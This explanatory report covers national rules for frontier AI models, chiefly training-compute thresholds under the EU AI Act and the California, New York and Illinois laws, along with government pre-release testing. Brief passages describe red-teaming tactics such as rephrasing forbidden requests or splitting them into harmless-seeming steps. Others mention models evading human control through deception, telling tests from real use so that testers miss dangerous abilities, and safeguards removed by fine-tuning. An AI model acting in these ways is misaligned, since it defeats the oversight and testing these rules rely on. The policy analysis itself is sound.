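# Risk Thresholds and Pre-Release Testing for Frontier AI Models: How National Rules Work

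## What frontier AI rules try to do, and which countries have them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI products each did one job. Since 2023, several governments have drawn up rules specifically for these models. The rules typically set a threshold for what counts as a frontier model, then require or ask developers of such models to check for severe dangers before release. The European Union and three US states have enacted binding laws of this kind, though two of the state laws do not take effect until January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test models by agreement with the companies. South Korea has a law with its own threshold, and China reviews chatbots and similar services before they reach the public, regardless of the model's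 size.

### Basic terms

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. To train the model, the developer feeds it examples, and a program repeatedly measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it.

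Many regulators measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of operations in the run. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed and is not used in the legal thresholds for models.

With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A developer may also keep a model for internal use, either before a release or instead of one.

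Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to get past a model's safeguards or make it behave dangerously. Testers might rephrase a forbidden request, or break it into small steps that each seem harmless, and record whether the model still refuses. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw.

### Why a few models get rules of their own

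Most AI regulation applies to particular uses. Rules on ranking job applicants, for example, apply whatever the size of the model, because large and small models can both treat applicants unfairly. This approach works badly for a model without a fixed use, whose worst applications may be ones that nobody advertised. Frontier rules therefore apply to the model and its developer, and they mostly concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

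The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a new class of models that find security flaws with extraordinary speed.

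The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Nobody showed that a novice had made one with a model's help, and it remains hard to tell how much the need to obtain materials still holds people back.

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of late 2025 were incapable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed AI acting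 outside human control among the risks that had recently drawn public attention.

Frontier AI rules in the United States and the EU address many of the same dangers. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its performance at dangerous tasks, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's frontier law, gives a similar list and adds crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, part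 of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as well as discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes.

The other reason for special treatment is that open weights cannot be recalled once released. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it. Users can also remove its safeguards through further training, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. Under Recital 112 of the AI Act, early notice to the regulator is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

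This argument is weaker for closed models, which the company can correct or withdraw for everyone at once, but it still partly applies. An attacker may need only the days between the release and the fix to cause harm. Someone could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report* reported no publicly confirmed cases as of December 2025. Other developers can also reproduce part of a model's ability by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

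How early a government should act remains an open question. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules introduced too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The chain from threshold to enforcement

Every regime builds some part of the same chain.

1. **Entry threshold.** A test, often the amount of training compute, decides whether a model or company falls under the rules at all.
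2. **Risk assessment.** The developer works out which severe harms the model could cause and which safeguards it needs.
3. **Tests before release.** The developer, an outside evaluator or a government body measures the model's dangerous abilities and tries to break its safeguards.
4. **Monitoring afterwards.** The developer watches for misuse and accidents once people are using the model, and reports serious incidents.
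5. **Enforcement.** An authority checks compliance and can impose penalties or, in some places, order a model off the market.

The EU has all five. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must tell the Commission when it knows that a model in development will belong to the most advanced class. *Recital 114* of the Act calls for evaluations before the model first goes on the market, including documented adversarial testing, and for continued risk assessment throughout the model's life. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, issue fines, and have a model restricted or recalled.

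California's rules are weaker in the middle of the chain. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on how it assesses and handles severe risks, and must summarize its assessments when it releases a model. But the law sets no particular standard for those assessments, so a developer that honestly describes a weak method may well comply. The American and British government programs consist mainly of step 3, and companies can legally decline to take part.

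### The EU's product tiers and its rules for models

The AI Act contains two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. The better-known set sorts AI products by use into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the European Commission noted when enforcement began. The rules for limited-risk systems mainly require transparency. Since August 2, 2026, for example, a chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems are classed as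 minimal or no risk, the lowest level.

The other set applies to general-purpose models, whatever products they end up in, and is the only one that concerns frontier models as such. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for sorting applications on top of such a model, the tool falls in the high-risk tier because of what it does, and the firm is responsible for it under the product rules. The model's developer has separate duties concerning weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whether or not the recruitment tool exists.

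### How the rules came about

The United States issued the first binding rules aimed specifically at frontier models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their red-team tests, but they did not need official approval to release a model. The order covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could define better criteria. President Trump rescinded it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

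The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, which is why the Act has two sets of rules. It entered into force on August 1, 2024. Duties for the most advanced models began a year later, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them on August 2, 2026. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show compliance. The AI Office still treats technical discussions with providers as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

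Companies were making voluntary commitments at the same time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No authority enforces these commitments, but they helped make the safety framework a standard document, which legislators could then require by law. The *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

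California first tried to legislate with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection applies to size thresholds in general, including those in most of the laws that followed. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The committee described the new bill as "very light-touch" in its analysis. By then, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

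New York and Illinois followed California. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted its law on July 6 and included an annual audit by an independent third party, a requirement California had dropped. Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The laws seem close to a common standard in their core definitions but more like a patchwork on audits and oversight.

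In the spring of 2026, after a year of dismantling its predecessor's safety policies, the US administration began discussing government review of new AI models. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024.

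How far the government should go was evidently in dispute. PBS reported that Trump called off a signing event in May out of concern for the American lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 encourages companies to give the government early access and, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. According to Forlini (2026), the White House has not released the resulting vetting framework to the public.

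Congress has produced drafts but no statute. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

### Jurisdictions in December 2026

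The table leaves out pending bills. The last four rows are countries without a frontier threshold in force.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | In force | Binding or voluntary | Does the state itself test models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Binding; the Code of Practice is voluntary | It can: the AI Office may request access to a model |
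| United States (federal) | Executive order of June 2, 2026; CAISI testing agreements | June 2026; first agreements 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, by agreement |
| California | SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Binding | No |
| New York | RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Binding from that date | No |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Binding from those dates | No; private auditors check compliance |
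| United Kingdom | No frontier statute; agreements with the UK AI Security Institute | Institute founded November 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, by agreement |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services: security assessment and filing | August 15, 2023 | Binding, for services to the public | Regulators may test a service during filing |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | Binding | Not as a condition of release |
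| Japan | AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Statute without penalties | No required tests |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Published November 2025 | Voluntary | No required tests |
| Canada | No general AI statute; the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 | None | Voluntary code for generative AI | No required tests |
| Australia | National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws | Published December 2025 | Policy and voluntary guidance | No required tests |

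## Thresholds based on training compute

Most of the binding frontier AI laws determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which regulators cannot measure before the model is finished.

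### Why lawmakers chose compute

The best reason to base thresholds on training compute is probably timing. A developer can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, but it has to reserve chips for a large training run beforehand. Recital 112 of the AI Act relies on this when it states that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate compute up front. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the Commission interprets the Act, therefore asks providers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins.

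Compute is also expensive, as a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 points out, which keeps small firms and university laboratories below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), data and compute. Prediction error does not measure danger, and its smooth decline does not show when a model will learn to exploit a software flaw. Still, when legislators were drafting these laws, larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable criterion for now, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

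### What each number does in law

The five jurisdictions attach different consequences to their numbers.

| Jurisdiction | Figure | Effect of crossing it | Can a provider contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk | Yes, with evidence about the model's capabilities |
| California | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | A foundation model is a "frontier model" by definition | No procedure in the definition |
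| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 floating-point operations | The system meets one of several conditions for safety duties | The other conditions must also hold |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation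 method.

A provider can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance by submitting benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats a dangerous model with good safeguards as one that still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. A model below the compute threshold is not presumed to be free of systemic risk, and the Commission can still designate it.

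The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this figure on eight models with very roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained solely to transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

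The American states use a definition without a presumption. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be trained on broad data, have a general purpose and be adaptable to many tasks. The law therefore covers such a model if it was trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not if it was trained with 9.9 × 10^25, regardless of how dangerous it is. Including integer operations closes a possible loophole, because some chips can do part of the work in whole numbers.

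A company becomes a "frontier developer" in California when it starts training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. It must then publish basic information about each new frontier model by the time of release and report serious incidents. It must also write a safety framework if its revenue is above a set threshold.

New York adopted the same definition by amendment. Its original act required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, and it separately covered any model distilled from a frontier model, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the cost test and the distillation rule. Illinois followed with an engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures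 Act*, that has the same compute threshold and counting rule. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions materially identical.

South Korea set its threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as a cumulative total of at least 10^26, so a system at exactly 10^26 is included, unlike in the American states. The more important difference is that compute alone is not enough. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a system must meet several criteria at once, including representing the state of the art. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes the same structure in the draft decree.

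### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, so multiplying it by N and D gives the total. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

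Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The model is therefore presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California.

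For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using the total by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

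A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. The European Commission multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example, it assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilization of 50%. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days.

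The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be at 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This may be why the Commission tells providers below the threshold, in its guidelines, to keep monitoring their use of compute throughout the model's life. The state laws give no method or margin of error.

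### What counts toward the total

A modern model goes through much more than one training run, so its total training compute depends on what the developer includes. The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). It apparently also includes reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's better answers, because it also changes the model's parameters.

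The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model generated, counts if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute for examples the developer discarded. If a developer generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. When a developer merges several models into one, it adds up the compute that went into each.

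The European Commission does not count compute used for evaluations and red-teaming toward a model's training compute, because these measure the model without improving it. It also excludes failed experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, and the training of "reward models", which score answers during reinforcement learning. The most consequential exclusion is the compute used to train a larger model, which the developer of a smaller model distilled from it need not count.

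Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are answers from a private model with 400 billion parameters. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 operations, which count toward the EU's threshold. The operations used to train the larger model do not count, even if there were 10^26 of them. The total is therefore 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

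California, New York and Illinois count compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, so a regulator and a developer close to the 10^26 threshold could reasonably disagree about whether generating it is part of a training run.

All these rules count the total compute used across training stages, so a model can cross a threshold after its release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that began at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass the EU threshold if later rounds of reinforcement learning added more than 10^24 FLOP.

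### Models that another company modifies

Many companies further train a model that someone else developed. If all of them had the duties of a frontier developer, a hospital that adapted an open-weight model to medical notes would have to assess the risk of cyberattacks. To avoid this, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

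For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take nearly ten months to perform that many. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say that few modifications currently reach the threshold. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

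A modifier often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. The cutoff then becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. As a result, for a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, a company without this information faces a cutoff roughly four times as strict as a company with it.

The Commission chose a relative rule because the same extra data takes more compute to process in a large model than in a small one. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuned models. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person" has used, which seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes another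 firm's model. The Illinois wording is less explicit on this point.

Neither approach deals well with removing a model's safeguards, the dangerous modification that needs the least compute. It takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of this. The Commission could in principle use this test to hold someone responsible for removing a model's safeguards, but the guidelines give no example of such a case.

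### How many models cross the lines

No public register lists every model's training compute. Many developers of closed models publish neither parameter counts nor token totals, so outsiders infer them from hardware, training time or performance. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months.

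Far fewer models have reached 10^26, and sources disagree about whether any had by early 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote after Illinois passed its bill, puts the number at "only a handful". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The second claim cannot be right, because Llama 3.1 came within a factor of three in 2024, which is less than one order of magnitude.

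South Korea's government also believed in January 2026 that no existing model met its criteria, according to Slashdot's news summary *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. That belief is easier to reconcile with a handful of models exceeding 10^26, because the Korean criteria include conditions besides training compute.

Forecasts show the number of models above the compute thresholds rising. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, extrapolated the growth in training compute and divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring cite unnamed analysts who project about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's range. These forecasts depend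 on whether companies keep expanding their training runs and how they divide their chips between one very large model and many smaller ones.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Under a fixed threshold, a rule meant for the frontier gradually comes to cover much of the industry. A moving threshold avoids this, but a company would have to know the size of its rivals' training runs to tell whether the law applied to it.

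### Does compute still track danger?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute, because Meta trained Llama on much more data. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. A threshold set between those two figures would still cover the weaker model and not the stronger one.

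Better methods explain much of this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The estimate is rough. The plausible range is five to 14 months per halving, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years. Across that range, a fixed threshold would stop covering some abilities within a few years.

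Distillation widens the gap between a model's training compute and its abilities, because the smaller model gains abilities from a larger one that someone else paid to train. New York's original law addressed distillation directly, but the legislature later removed the provision.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that developers can also improve results by using more compute during inference, when someone uses the model. The model might write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or try a task many times and keep the best attempt. None of this compute counts toward the training total. Two customers with the same model can get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much they spend. Ord expects that if this kind of scaling grows quickly, it will undermine governance based on training thresholds. The effects of scaling up inference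 during training are less clear, and much of that compute would count under the rules on synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading closed models on many benchmarks when it came out, although its training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Evidence that capable models fall below the thresholds is more indirect for 2026, because so few developers publish their compute figures. If only a handful of models exceed 10^26, as Crowell & Moring report, many capable models remain outside the American state laws.

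Defenders of the thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. They defend it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny by other means, such as capability evaluations. They argue that no other measure is as suitable for this purpose, because compute is quantifiable, available early and open to checks by outsiders. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also treat the threshold as a first step that other criteria should complement.

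The strength of this defense depends on how the law handles the filter's mistakes. Catching too many models is a nuisance, but regulators can correct it by letting providers show that their models are harmless. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the law needs another way to cover it. The EU has both remedies, so the defense works fairly well there, but the state definitions have neither. California's legislature was evidently aware of the problem, since its findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation.

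### Official reviews of the numbers

The Commission can change the EU's figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi found.

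Calling the 10^25 threshold outdated can mean that it is too low or too high. The growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that only matches GPT-4 is no longer one of them. However, developers need less compute over time to reach any given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when better models appear. The Act's wording favors raising the threshold, but its purpose of preventing large-scale harm supports this less.

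California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026 and lists what the review must consider. The criteria include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor compute over most alternatives, although compute is hard for outsiders to verify while companies keep their training figures secret. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of the state law.

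The entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register, California Agency Reports, shows the deadline but no completed report. Any recommendation would go to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt it. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can use its annual reports, starting in 2028, to suggest changes. The Illinois bill provides for similar reports from 2029.

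Federal officials provide less of a model than California's criteria imply. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing contains no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover, as Crowell & Moring note.

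## Thresholds based on revenue, reach and official designation

Training compute often determines whether a model falls under a set of rules, but other tests can change the result. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the top category, and the European Commission can place a model in that category even if it used little compute. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

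### How a model enters the EU's top category

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of models above the compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the first route, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

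The provider can contest the classification in the same notice. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Since the model may still be in training, the European Commission (2025) accepts forecast benchmark scores as well as measured ones. The Commission compares these scores with those of the most advanced models at the time of the notice, and also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. If it plans to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and hears the provider's reply.

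A successful provider is free of the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, such as when further training makes the model much stronger. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such cases, but there could be many as the frontier moves further above the fixed compute threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026.

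Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for these decisions. The first four, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Training cost, time or energy use can help indicate the compute. The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. The last two concern reach. The sixth is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the seventh is the number of registered end users.

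Only the business-user criterion includes a numerical threshold. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model doesn't have to score highly on every criterion, and a provider can't easily predict the outcome. The Commission can make the criteria more specific, but LexisNexis reported in February 2026 that an internal note listed this work as "de-prioritised".

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

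As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated a model under these rules or accepted a provider's arguments against classification. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. The Commission may have accepted some providers' arguments privately, since notices and replies are confidential.

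The AI Office treats some companies as providers of models with systemic risk, the top category. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for these providers. The office still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

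The EU separately designates services under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026. Designation depends on the size of a service's audience, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law does not classify the underlying model, so a service built on a dangerous model would escape designation if it had few users.

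### The $500 million line in the US states

California applies its revenue test only to companies that count as frontier developers because of their compute. Such a company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory owned by a big technology group therefore counts as large even if it earns nothing itself. An independent laboratory whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes large in January 2028.

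Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes the main duties that apply above and below the threshold.

| Duty under California's SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
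| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
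| Give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns | No | Yes |

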